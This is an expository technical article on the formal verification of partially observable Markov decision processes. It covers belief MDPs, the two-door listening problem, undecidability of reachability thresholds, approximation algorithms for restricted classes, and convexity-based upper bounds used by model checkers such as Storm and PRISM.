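# Verifying partially observable Markov decision processes: approximate methods and runtime shields

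## What verification asks when the state is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment that changes partly by chance and whose true state the agent cannot see. The agent receives only observations, such as sensor readings, and several states may produce the same observation. Karl Johan Åström introduced the model in 1965. Researchers now use it for robots with noisy sensors, medical treatment under an uncertain diagnosis, and dialogue software that must infer what a speaker wants. Verifying a POMDP means proving a statement about the probability of an event, for instance that an intruder enters a guarded room with probability at most 0.1, whatever the intruder does. Runtime shields, which block an agent's unsafe actions while it operates, use the same definitions.

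### When the agent sees the state

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the simpler model in which the agent sees the state. It has a finite set of states, one of them initial, and a finite set of actions. For every state s and every action a available in s, it gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that the next state is s′. This probability does not depend on anything that happened before s. The model assigns no probabilities to the agent's choices. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, describe such choices as unquantified; a designer or an adversary may control them.

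A policy is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, based on what has happened so far. Once the policy is fixed, every event has a definite probability. The most important event in verification is entering a given set of states, such as those in which a robot has collided. The reachability probability is the probability of ever entering that set, with no time limit or discounting. The value is the highest or lowest reachability probability, depending on the question, that any allowed policy can achieve or approach.

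Verification does not use discounting, unlike most planning research, which usually shrinks the weight of an event by a constant factor for every step before it. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that discounting is equivalent to ending the run at each step with a small fixed probability. With a factor of 0.95, a collision at step 100 counts for about 0.006 of a collision at the start. Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, consider discounting inadequate for some safety analyses because it understates the probability of reaching a bad state late.

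For an MDP the highest reachability probability is easy to compute. In a target state it is 1. In any other state it equals the best, over the available actions, of the average of the probabilities in the successor states. Value iteration turns this into a procedure. It starts with x₀(s) = 1 in target states and 0 elsewhere, and then repeats, for every state s outside the target,

xₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · xₙ(s′).

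After n rounds, xₙ(s) is the highest probability of reaching the target within n steps, so it approaches the value from below. Linear programming computes the value directly by finding the smallest non-negative numbers x(s) that equal 1 in the target and satisfy x(s) ≥ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) for every action a in every other state s. As Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recall in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, this takes polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. What can happen from a state does not depend on how the agent got there, so a memoryless policy, which selects actions based only on the current state, attains the value.

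In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial for the open-source model checker Storm, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) run such a check on a children's board game. Players roll a die to pick fruit from four trees before a raven reaches the orchard. They have a choice only when the die shows a basket, which lets them take any fruit. The model has about 22,500 states. Storm computes 0.6314 as the highest probability of winning and returns a policy with one action per state. Storm's default precision is 10⁻⁶; with the precision loosened to 0.1, it returned 0.5815.

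### When the agent does not

A POMDP adds to an MDP a finite set of observations and a function that assigns one of them to each state. States with the same observation must offer the same actions, since otherwise the available actions would help distinguish them. The policies of a POMDP are observation-based, meaning that they make the same choice after any two histories with the same sequence of observations and actions. Sensors that err at random fit this definition if the state includes the latest reading. Many papers instead let each observation occur with some probability. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues note in *Revelations* (2024) that the two forms are interchangeable, though the conversion makes the number of states grow linearly with the number of possible readings.

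The underlying MDP, which ignores the observations, can be checked with fast, mature tools, but its policies may use information that the system hides. Bork and colleagues give the example of Mastermind, a game in which one player guesses a code set by the other. The common version, with four pegs and six colours, has 1,296 codes. If the code is random, an adversary who cannot see it names it on the first try with probability 1/1,296. The underlying MDP gives probability 1, because there the adversary can see the code. A designer who needs the probability of a first-try break-in to stay below 0.1 and relies on the MDP would therefore reject a system that meets the requirement.

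When a controller chooses the actions, by contrast, the underlying MDP gives results that are too optimistic. *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (Norman, Parker and Zou, 2015) gives a small example in which a random choice determines whether the controller should wait zero time units or one before moving on. A controller that sees the outcome always waits the right time and reaches its target with probability 1, but one that does not see it has to wait equally long in both cases and succeeds with probability at most 0.5. The gap can be much smaller. When Volk and colleagues let another player secretly steal fruit at random before the orchard game begins, the highest probability of winning was 0.66574 for players who see the trees and 0.65986 for players who do not.

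Both errors arise because every observation-based policy is also a policy of the underlying MDP, so the MDP takes its maximum or minimum over a larger set. Its highest reachability probability is never below the POMDP's, and its lowest is never above the POMDP's. The MDP check is worth running first because it takes less computation and one of its two possible answers is conclusive. If an adversary that sees the full state stays under the threshold, so does one that sees less. Likewise, if no controller that sees the full state can meet the requirement, no controller limited to observations can. The check is inconclusive if the fully informed adversary reaches the threshold or a fully informed controller succeeds.

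A policy with memory can sometimes reconstruct hidden information, so hiding it does not always lower the value. In the orchard game without the theft, players who cannot see the trees win with the same probability as players who can, because they know how much fruit there was at the start and can count what they have taken. In other cases, memory recovers only part of the loss. In a POMDP with nine states and five observations from Bork and colleagues, a policy that sees the state reaches the target with probability 1, while the best memoryless observation-based policy reaches it with probability 37/64, or about 0.58. A policy that acts differently on its first step reaches 0.639, some policy achieves 0.65, and none achieves 0.7. A check that considered only memoryless policies would therefore underestimate the adversary.

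### Beliefs

An observation-based policy may depend on a history of any length. There is a more compact way to carry the same information. A belief is the probability distribution over states that follows from the observations and actions so far. Suppose the current belief is b, the agent takes action a and then receives observation z. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(z | s′, a) · Σₛ b(s) · P(s, a, s′) / Pr(z | b, a).

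The sum is the probability of arriving in s′. The factor O(z | s′, a) is the probability of observing z on arrival, which is 1 or 0 if the state determines the observation. The denominator, the overall probability of observing z, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east. The agent recognises the third square, the goal, when it arrives there, but the other three look alike. At first, the agent is equally likely to be on any of those three. Each move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent one square west, unless a wall at the end of the corridor stops it. If the agent moves east and does not see the goal, its belief in squares one, two and four becomes 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.100, 0.164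 and 0.736. The agent can then be fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, although it has only observed that it is not at the goal.

The belief is a sufficient statistic, so an agent that knows its belief can learn nothing more about the present state from the past. One can therefore treat beliefs as the states of a new process, the belief MDP. Taking action a in belief b leads to the updated belief for observation z with probability Pr(z | b, a). The agent can always compute its belief, so this process is fully observable. Its target states are the beliefs that assign all probability to target states of the original POMDP.

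Bork and colleagues state as a theorem that the belief MDP has the same value as the POMDP, because the policies of the two models correspond. The initial belief and the history of actions and observations determine the current belief, so an agent in the POMDP can follow any policy of the belief MDP by keeping track of its belief. Conversely, a policy based on beliefs can match any policy based on the whole history, because two histories that end in the same belief have the same prospects. The agent must recognise the target when it gets there, since otherwise it could reach the target without its belief ever assigning probability 1 to the target. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that this condition involves no loss of generality, because one can merge all target states into a single permanent state with its own observation without changing the value.

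The belief MDP is fully observable, but it is usually infinite, since even two states have uncountably many probability distributions over them. From a fixed initial belief the agent can reach only countably many of these, because each action has finitely many possible observations. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) uses this to treat POMDPs as a special case of countable MDPs. The reachable part is finite if the POMDP has no cycles, though it may be exponentially large, and it can be infinite if there are cycles. In the infinite case, value iteration cannot cover all states, linear programming has infinitely many unknowns, and no algorithm can compute the value for every POMDP.

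Software tools are also less developed for POMDPs than for MDPs. Andriushchenko and colleagues, reporting on a 2023 comparison of verification tools, described tool support for POMDPs as still in its infancy. By 2026, Volk and colleagues could use Storm to explore part of the belief MDP of the orchard game with theft and obtain lower and upper bounds that agreed to five decimal places, but the check took significantly longer than the one for the MDP.

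### The two-door problem

Kaelbling and colleagues also introduced the best-known small POMDP, the Tiger problem. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can open a door or listen for the tiger, which identifies the correct door 85% of the time. In the original version, the agent receives 10 for finding the reward, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening. After a door opens, the tiger moves to a random door and the game continues. With discounting, the optimal policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. Opening a door after one reading would bring 0.85 · 10 − 0.15 · 100 = −6.5 on average, while a lead of two raises the average to about 6.7.

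For reachability, Fijalkow and colleagues regard the version in which opening a door ends the game as the natural one. The two-door problem is that version, without rewards or costs:

- One of two doors is safe, each with probability 1/2, and it remains the safe one throughout.
- The agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door.
- Listening gives a reading that points to one of the doors. With probability 0.85 it points to the safe one.
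- Opening the safe door leads to a permanent goal state, and opening the other leads to a permanent bad state. The agent recognises both.
- The agent may listen as often as it likes, and its aim is to open the safe door.

Listening does not move anything, so the belief update is simple. After one reading for the left door, the belief that the left door is safe is 0.5 · 0.85 / (0.5 · 0.85 + 0.5 · 0.15) = 0.85. A second reading for the left door raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225/0.745 ≈ 0.970, and a third to 0.995. A reading for the right door cancels one for the left, so it returns a belief of 0.85 to exactly 1/2. The belief depends only on the lead, which is how many more readings one door has than the other. With a lead of k, the belief in the favoured door is 1 / (1 + (3/17)ᵏ), where 3/17 is the ratio of 0.15 to 0.85. The lead can be any whole number, so even this toy example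 has infinitely many reachable beliefs. They lie along a line with 1/2 in the middle, and each reading moves the belief one place along the line.

One policy is to listen until one door has a lead of k and then open it. The readings favour the safe door on average, so with probability 1 some door eventually gets this lead. At that point, the probability of success equals the belief that the favoured door is safe.

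| Lead before opening | Probability of opening the safe door | Average number of readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 0.9990 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 7.1 |

The probabilities in the middle column come as close to 1 as one likes, so the value of the two-door problem is 1. Yet no policy attains it. A policy that never opens a door never reaches the goal. Any other policy opens a door, with positive probability, after some finite series of readings. Wrong readings could have produced that series, so the belief in the chosen door is still below 1 and the policy fails with positive probability. Whatever policy the agent has, a more patient one does better. (A single additional reading may not help. With a lead of two, the next reading leaves the same door in front whichever way it points, and the agent would open the same door as before. The gain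 comes from holding out for a larger lead.)

This could not happen in a finite MDP, where some memoryless policy always attains the value. In the belief MDP of the two-door problem, the value is 1 at every belief the agent can reach while listening, because it can always keep listening to build a larger lead. Opening a door succeeds with probability less than 1, whereas listening keeps the value at 1. An agent that picks the action with the highest value at every belief will therefore listen forever and reach the goal with probability 0, even if it knows the values exactly.

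Belly and colleagues distinguish between an objective with value 1, meaning that policies can bring its probability arbitrarily close to 1, and an almost-sure policy, which achieves probability 1. In their version of the Tiger problem, listening occasionally produces a signal that is possible only when the tiger is on one particular side. However rare the signal, an agent that waits for it before opening a door wins with probability 1. Without such a signal, an agent with an 85% accurate sensor can bring its probability of winning closer to 1 by listening longer, but can never reach 1.

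### The adversary's question and the controller's

Two similar questions about a POMDP need separate treatment. The adversary's question is whether every observation-based policy keeps the probability of reaching a bad state at or below a threshold. It applies when someone the designer does not control, such as an intruder or a user of a security protocol, makes the choices. The answer depends on the highest probability of reaching a bad state under any such policy. The controller's question is whether at least one observation-based policy keeps the probability within the threshold. It applies when the designer makes the choices and wants a policy to install. The answer depends on the lowest probability of reaching a bad state, or on the highest probability of reaching a goal state if the requirement concerns one instead.

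The two-door problem can illustrate either. Suppose the agent is an intruder, the safe door leads to a vault, and the owner accepts a probability of entry of at most 0.9. If an alarm leaves the intruder time for only one reading, the highest probability of entry is 0.85 and the vault passes. In the underlying MDP, where the intruder can see the state, the probability is 1 and the vault fails. A second reading doesn't help the intruder, because it either agrees with the first and leaves the choice of door unchanged, or disagrees and cancels it out. With three readings, the intruder can follow the majority, which is right with probability 0.939, so the vault fails. With unlimited time the value is 1, so the vault fails for any threshold below 1.

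Suppose the agent is a rescue robot that its designer has to program. If the robot only has to stay out of the bad state, it can listen forever. A useful requirement also includes progress, for instance that the robot opens the safe door with probability at least 0.99. It can meet this requirement by waiting for a lead of three before opening a door. No policy opens the safe door with probability 1, although the value is 1 because policies can get arbitrarily close. Checking the underlying MDP, whose value is also 1, gives the wrong answer for this requirement, because there the robot can see which door is safe and open it.

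The two questions also require different evidence. A single bad policy is enough to answer the adversary's question with no, but a yes covers infinitely many policies and requires a proved upper bound on the highest probability. For the controller, one good policy is enough for a yes, while a no requires a proof about all policies. Bork and colleagues stress that methods which search for good policies, under discounting or with limited memory, may well find one that is nearly optimal but cannot show that no better one exists, which is what the designer needs to know when facing an adversary.

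## Stating the question and checking whether it can be decided

In the vault and rescue-robot examples, the requirement concerned a single event, the opening of the right door. Requirements on real systems often involve order or repetition as well. A robot may have to charge before it enters a tunnel, or keep returning to its base. Adding memory to the model can often turn such a requirement into a reachability question, but for POMDPs there is often no algorithm that can answer that question.

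### From a formula to a target set

Verification tools usually take requirements as formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. LTL combines state labels, such as "base" or "collision", with the operators X (at the next step), F (at some point), G (at every step) and U (until). The formula G ¬collision requires the robot never to collide, and ¬tunnel U charged requires it to stay out of the tunnel until it has charged.

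A standard algorithm translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels as they occur and always has exactly one next state. The product of the POMDP and the automaton runs the two side by side, and its states are pairs (s, q) of a model state and an automaton state. Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the original probability P(s, a, s′), where q′ is the automaton's next state after it reads the labels of s′. The pair (s, q) has the same observation as s, because the automaton may read labels that the agent cannot see, and an observation that included q would reveal them. The agent therefore has the same policies in the product as in the original model, and each policy produces the same runs with the same probabilities.

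Suppose the agent in the two-door problem must open the safe door, but only after at least two readings. If r means that a reading has just arrived, the formula is X r ∧ X X r ∧ F goal. Its automaton needs five states: no reading yet, one reading, two or more readings, accepted, and failed. If we treat readings as signals that accompany a step, the two-door problem has four states (left door safe, right door safe, goal, and bad), and the agent can reach ten states of the product. The target is the product state (goal, accepted). An agent that opens the safe door too early ends in (goal, failed). The value is still 1, because an agent that waits for a large lead takes at least two readings anyway.

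The reduction to reachability works for every formula that a finite run can settle. Once a run has satisfied F goal, later events cannot change the result, so the target is the set of pairs with an accepting automaton state. For G ¬collision, a finite run can show only that the formula is violated, so the target is the set of pairs in which the automaton has failed. The highest probability of satisfying the formula is then 1 minus the lowest probability of reaching that target. The number of automaton states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but common requirements need only a few.

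Other formulas depend on the whole infinite run. G F base requires the robot to return to its base infinitely often, and F G stable requires a system to eventually settle and stay settled. No finite run can prove or refute either formula. The automata for such formulas accept a run based on which states it visits infinitely often. The simplest such rule, the Büchi condition, requires infinitely many visits to a given set of states. Baier, Bertrand and Größer (2009), in *Probabilistic Automata over Infinite Words*, recall that deterministic automata with this rule cannot express properties such as F G stable. The parity condition, which covers all of LTL, gives each state a number and requires the highest number that occurs infinitely often to be even.

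In an MDP, a further step reduces even these formulas to reachability. An end component is a set of states, with some actions for each, in which the agent can stay forever and move from any state to any other. Under every policy, almost every run eventually stays in one end component. The highest probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the highest probability of reaching an end component in which the agent can satisfy it. This step fails for POMDPs because the agent may never learn which end component it is in. Fijalkow and colleagues link this failure to the undecidability of many questions about infinite runs.

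### Why no algorithm answers the threshold question

Even plain reachability is undecidable for POMDPs in general. The proof uses an older model, the probabilistic finite automaton, which has finitely many states and reads a word (a finite sequence of letters). Each letter moves the automaton to a random next state, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. The probability that it accepts the word is the probability that it ends in an accepting state. The emptiness problem is to decide whether the automaton accepts no word with probability above a given threshold λ. No algorithm solves this problem for all automata. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) lists three proofs, the earliest by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda in 1969. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024) shows that the problem remains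 undecidable for a single automaton with varying starting distributions, so the difficulty does not come from large models.

The result carries over to POMDPs in four steps.

1. Treat the letters as actions and give all states the same observation. The automaton is now a POMDP. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs*, call such a model a blind POMDP.
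2. The agent learns nothing as it goes along, so a policy without random choices is just a fixed sequence of actions, in other words a word. A policy with random choices is a mixture of words. Its success probability is an average over them, so at least one word does as well.
3. Acceptance depends on where the automaton is at the end of the word, while reachability counts any visit. To bridge the difference, add an action "stop" that leads from accepting states to a goal and from all other states to a dead end. An agent that plays the word w and then stops reaches the goal with exactly the probability that the automaton accepts w.
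4. The highest probability of reaching the goal therefore exceeds λ if and only if the automaton accepts some word with probability above λ. An algorithm that compared the highest reachability probability of any POMDP with a threshold would also solve the emptiness problem.

The adversary's question, whether every observation-based policy keeps the probability at or below λ, is thus undecidable.

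Anne Condon and Richard Lipton's 1989 proof illustrates where the difficulty comes from. A word can encode a supposed run of a simple computer with two counters. The automaton has too little memory to store the counters, but it can use coin flips to test whether each step follows from the one before. If the computer halts, a word that repeats its true run often enough passes with high probability, but if it never halts, every word contains errors and passes only with low probability. An algorithm for the emptiness problem could therefore decide which programs halt, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

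The two probabilities in this proof lie far apart, so a rough estimate is no easier to compute than an exact answer. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Condon drew this conclusion for planning in 2003. No algorithm can tell POMDPs whose highest reachability probability is above 2/3 from those where it is below 1/3, even if every POMDP it is given belongs to one of these two groups. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* gives a version with 1 − ε and ε in place of 2/3 and 1/3, for any ε between 0 and 1/2. So no algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/2 for every POMDP, although always answering 1/2 guarantees an error of at most 1/2. Whether the highest probability is exactly 1, as in the two-door problem, is also undecidable.

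Despite these results, a program can confirm that the value exceeds λ whenever it does. For each number of steps n in turn, the program computes the highest probability of reaching the target within n steps, which is possible because only finitely many beliefs are involved. In the two-door problem this probability rises from 0.85 with one reading to 0.973 with five. In every POMDP it approaches the value from below as n grows, so if the value exceeds λ, the program eventually finds a policy whose probability of reaching the target also exceeds λ. If the value does not exceed λ, the program may run forever without establishing this. Fijalkow and colleagues point out that a policy with finite memory can always come as close to the value as desired by imitating a good policy for enough steps. But no general formula can give a number of steps that is always enough, because it would turn the program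 into an approximation algorithm, which cannot exist.

### Why the lowest probability is easier

The lowest reachability probability can be approximated to any precision in every POMDP. *An algorithmic approximation of the infimum reachability probability for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (Giro, 2010) proved this for models without observations. For a lower bound, the algorithm tries all words of length r and takes the smallest probability of reaching the target within r steps. Any infinite word gives an upper bound, and the algorithm tries those made of at most r letters followed by a repeating loop of at most 2ⁿ letters, where n is the number of states. Loops of this length suffice because a word that avoids the target in the long run must keep most of the probability within sets of states from which its remaining letters never reach the target. There are only 2ⁿ sets of states. Both bounds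 converge to the lowest probability as r grows, so the algorithm can stop when they are close enough.

*Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* extends the result to POMDPs with observations by exploring the belief MDP. The algorithm first finds all belief supports (the sets of states with positive probability under a belief) from which some policy is certain to avoid the target. There are finitely many supports, and this computation always ends. The algorithm then explores beliefs step by step and stops wherever a belief gives probability at least 1 − ε to one of these supports. From there the agent can avoid the target with probability at least 1 − ε, so counting the belief as safe adds an error of at most ε.

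The paper illustrates this with a POMDP in which the agent may have arrived in a harmless state but can never be sure of it. After n identical observations, its belief in the harmless state is (3ⁿ − 1)/(3ⁿ + 1), so the first three values are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.929. The target always remains possible, so an exploration that stopped only at certainty would never end. With ε = 1/8, the exploration ends after the third observation.

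The exploration also ends in the general case, because from any belief that does not count as safe, every policy reaches the target within a fixed number of steps with at least some fixed probability. The probability of reaching neither the target nor a safe belief therefore shrinks to zero. This argument gives little information about practical running times. For a POMDP with four states, a smallest transition probability of 0.15 and ε = 0.01, the fixed probability in the proof is below 10⁻⁸³.

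The same exploration does not work for the highest probability, because the agent can put off its decision forever. Suppose the sensor in the two-door problem is useless and points to the safe door only half the time. The highest probability of success is then 1/2. Exploring to any depth gives a lower bound of 1/2, but a simple upper bound that counts everything unexplored as a success stays at 1, since the agent may still be listening when the exploration stops. A program could detect the loop in this example because the belief never changes, but beliefs generally keep changing, and no algorithm can detect every case in which further delay is pointless.

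The difficulty disappears if each delay may end the game. Suppose the sensor is again right 85% of the time, but each attempt to listen sets off an alarm with probability 0.1, which ends the game before a reading arrives. After n attempts, the game is still going with probability at most 0.9ⁿ. This tends to 0 as n grows, so the two bounds converge. The value is 0.9 · 0.85 = 0.765, which the agent attains by opening a door after one reading.

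Even with approximation, it is undecidable whether some policy avoids the target with at least a given probability, because converging bounds never answer the question if the lowest probability of reaching the target lies exactly on the threshold. A designer who can accept a small tolerance does not face this problem.

### What this means for the adversary and the controller

An intruder who tries to enter a guarded room maximises the probability of a bad event, so this probability cannot be approximated in general. A search can find an attack whose probability of success is above the threshold, if one exists, but no method can certify every secure system as secure. The problem is easier when the adversary tries to prevent a good event. In Giro's motivating example, a system should send a message with probability at least 0.8, whatever inputs it receives from an environment that cannot see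 its state. The algorithm can check this requirement up to a tolerance because it concerns a minimum probability.

A controller that only has to avoid a bad state also minimises a probability. Its designer can compute the lowest possible risk to any precision, and some policy attains it exactly. If the controller must also make progress, as the rescue robot must, the problem is again to maximise a probability. A program can then find a policy whose probability exceeds the threshold if there is one, but a failed search does not show that none exists.

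### Other questions about POMDPs

The table compares the computational difficulty of common questions in the two models. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable in exponential time, and no algorithm solves them in polynomial time. A reach-avoid specification requires the agent to reach goal states almost surely (with probability 1) and bad states with probability 0.

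| Question | MDP | POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Can the total reward over a limited number of steps reach a threshold? | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Can the discounted reward reach a threshold? | polynomial time | undecidable, but any precision is possible |
| Is the highest reachability probability above a threshold? | polynomial time | undecidable, and no approximation algorithm exists |
| Is the lowest reachability probability at or below a threshold? | polynomial time | undecidable, but any precision is possible |
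| Can the agent meet a reach-avoid specification? | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can the agent visit a set infinitely often, almost surely? | polynomial time | decidable |
| Can the agent visit a set infinitely often, with positive probability? | polynomial time | undecidable |
| Can the agent stay in a set from some point on, almost surely? | polynomial time | undecidable |

The entry on limited steps assumes that the number of steps is no larger than the model. For unlimited runs, *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* credits Madani and colleagues with a proof that policy existence is undecidable for POMDPs under all the main ways of adding up rewards. Discounting still allows approximation, because late rewards hardly count. If each step brings a reward between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, the rewards after the first 149 steps add less than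 0.01 in total, so a planner can ignore them. Even 149 steps may involve far too many beliefs to compute, though. For costs without discounting, Chatterjee and colleagues proved that no algorithm can approximate the lowest expected total cost of reaching a target with probability 1 if costs may be positive or negative. If all costs are positive, an algorithm can approximate it, but the worst-case running time is double exponential.

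Almost-sure reachability is decidable because it depends only on the belief's support, which is the set of possible states, and there are finitely many supports. Whether states can be visited infinitely often with positive probability also depends on the exact probabilities in the belief.

A repeated version of the two-door problem shows why. Each time the agent opens the safe door, a new round begins with the safe door chosen at random, while opening the wrong door ends the game. The agent aims to open the safe door infinitely often. If it waits for the same lead in every round, it has the same chance of failing each time and will almost surely fail at some point. If it instead waits for a lead of k in round k, it survives that round with probability 1/(1 + (3/17)ᵏ), and its chance of never failing is the product of these probabilities over all rounds, about 0.82. This strategy requires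 a lead that grows without limit, which an agent with finite memory cannot track, and any such agent has zero chance of opening the safe door infinitely often.

Baier and colleagues proved that the general question is undecidable. Their proof again treats words as policies for a POMDP with a single observation, but the words are infinite. For the almost-sure version, they gave a decision procedure that tracks sets of possible states.

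### Revealing POMDPs

More questions can be decided for some restricted classes of POMDPs. Belly and colleagues study models in which the agent learns the exact state from time to time. They call a history a revelation if only one state is possible after it. A POMDP is weakly revealing if, under every policy, infinitely many revelations occur almost surely. Systems that reset repeatedly and signal each reset have this property. A POMDP is strongly revealing if every possible transition can occur with a signal that identifies the new state.

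A program can check whether a POMDP is strongly revealing in polynomial time by confirming that each transition has such a signal. Deciding whether a POMDP is weakly revealing is EXPTIME-complete. Belly and colleagues describe a weakly revealing POMDP with n + 2 states in which the first revelation cannot occur before step 2ⁿ − 1.

For strongly revealing POMDPs, it is decidable whether some policy satisfies a given LTL formula almost surely. The algorithm replaces the POMDP with a finite MDP whose states are the belief supports, and gives each support the highest parity number of any state in it. For POMDPs in general, this method can wrongly report either that such a policy exists or that none does, because it ignores the probabilities within a belief. Strong revelations make the answer correct by preventing uncertainty from building up. For weakly revealing POMDPs, the method still works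 if the parity numbers are 0, 1 and 2, which covers both visiting certain states infinitely often and eventually staying within a set of states. If the parity numbers are 1, 2 and 3, the problem is undecidable. In the counterexample to the method, the winning policy must wait longer and longer, as in the repeated two-door problem, even though the state becomes known infinitely often.

The two-door problem is not revealing in either sense, since an agent that only listens never becomes certain. Revealing POMDPs can still help with such models. Any POMDP can be modified by adding, after each step, a small probability of an extra signal that reveals the new state. The extra signals can only help the agent, so if no policy satisfies the requirement almost surely in the modified model, none does in the original. Belly and colleagues recommend this as a second check when the underlying MDP does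 not settle the question.

The second check can rule out more than the first. In one of their examples, the agent must choose between two actions after its first move, and the right choice depends on the hidden state. The agent always succeeds in the underlying MDP. In the revealing version, the signal may fail to arrive in time, so no policy succeeds almost surely, and therefore none does in the original either. A positive answer for the revealing version proves nothing about the original model. In the two-door problem, for example, almost-sure success is possible in the revealing version only because of the rare revealing signals.

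### Posterior-deterministic POMDPs

Fijalkow and colleagues (2026) found that even the highest reachability probability can be approximated in posterior-deterministic POMDPs. A POMDP is posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the next observation leave at most one possible next state. One can check this by counting the possible next states for every combination of state, action and observation. The number of states an agent considers possible never increases in such a model, so once the agent knows the state, it will always know it.

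The two-door problem belongs to the class because listening does not change which door is safe, and the agent observes the outcome after it opens a door. The original Tiger problem is outside the class because the agent does not see where the tiger moves after each opening. The four-square corridor of Kaelbling and colleagues is also outside, because an agent that tries to move east from the first square may reach the second or stay where it is, and the two squares look the same. The class does include models with a fixed but unknown parameter, such as which of several diseases a patient has, if the rest of the state is visible and the agent starts with a probability for each possibility.

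The algorithm explores the belief MDP from the initial belief and keeps a lower and an upper bound. To make the bounds meet, it has to handle agents that delay forever, so it looks for groups of belief supports in which the agent can stay indefinitely. These groups are the counterparts of end components in an MDP, and the algorithm treats them in one of two ways.

If some of the possible states produce observations with different probabilities, the agent can tell those states apart to any required level of confidence by staying in the group long enough. The algorithm then splits the belief into classes of states that the agent cannot distinguish, computes the value of each class separately, and averages these values, weighted by the probabilities of the classes, to get the value of the belief. If the agent learns nothing by staying in the group, only finitely many beliefs can occur there,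 and the algorithm tries every way of leaving the group and takes the best.

In the two-door problem, the agent can listen forever while both doors remain possible. The probabilities of the readings depend on which door is safe, so the algorithm splits the belief. An agent that knows the safe door succeeds with probability 1, so the value is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 1. The algorithm computes this value without examining any of the infinitely many beliefs that listening can produce. With the useless sensor, the agent learns nothing by listening and can leave only by opening one of the doors. Either choice succeeds with probability 1/2, so the value is 1/2, and the upper bound no longer stays at 1.

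Some states become ever less likely without becoming impossible, so the algorithm also removes from a belief any state whose probability is below ε/(2n), where n is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. Since the set of possible states never grows, the algorithm makes at most n such removals along any branch of the exploration, and the total loss is at most ε/2. In a general POMDP, new states could keep entering the belief, and these losses could add up without limit.

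The running time is at most triply exponential in the size of the model, so the result is more useful as a proof that approximation is possible than as a practical method. The model checkers Storm and PRISM accept any POMDP and compute sound lower and upper bounds on its reachability probabilities, but they do not guarantee in general that the bounds will meet.

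## Proving an upper bound by simplifying the space of beliefs

To prove that no policy exceeds a given probability threshold, Storm and PRISM replace the belief MDP with a finite MDP whose highest reachability probability is at least as high. If the finite MDP's highest probability is at or below the threshold, then no observation-based policy of the POMDP exceeds the threshold. Below, "value" means the highest reachability probability. With the inequalities reversed, the same methods give lower bounds on the lowest reachability probability.

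### The value is convex in the belief

Fix a policy and let p(s) be the probability that it reaches the target if the hidden state is s. From belief b, the policy then reaches the target with probability Σₛ b(s) · p(s), which is a linear function of b. The value V(b) is the upper limit of these linear functions over all policies, and such a limit is always convex. For any two beliefs b₁ and b₂ with the same observation and any weight w between 0 and 1,

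V(w · b₁ + (1 − w) · b₂) ≤ w · V(b₁) + (1 − w) · V(b₂).

The inequality means that extra information never makes an agent do worse. Suppose a coin toss decides whether b₁ or b₂ describes the situation. The left-hand side is the value for an agent that does not learn the result, and the right-hand side is the value for one that does. The informed agent can always ignore the result, so it does at least as well.

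The shape is easy to see in a variant of the two-door problem where listening is impossible. Let b be the probability that the left door is safe. Opening the left door succeeds with probability b and opening the right door with probability 1 − b, so V(b) = max(b, 1 − b). The graph falls from 1 at b = 0 to 1/2 at b = 1/2, then rises back to 1 at b = 1. A straight line segment between two points of the graph never runs below it, so its height is an upper bound on V between those points.

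### Cutting off the exploration

Every belief is a mix of beliefs that are certain of one state. Convexity therefore gives

V(b) ≤ Σₛ b(s) · V(certain of s) ≤ Σₛ b(s) · M(s),

where M(s) is the highest reachability probability from s in the underlying MDP. The first step reveals the present state to the agent once, and the second reveals all later states too. A single MDP check yields M(s) for every state, after which a tool can bound any belief with one sum.

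This allows a cut-off, which stops exploring the belief MDP at a belief b and instead uses a sound upper bound U(b) on the probability of reaching the target from b. The tool adds a transition from b to the target with probability U(b) and one to a dead end with the remaining probability. The simplest choice, U(b) = 1, treats every belief where exploration stops as certain to reach the target, but the sum above is often lower.

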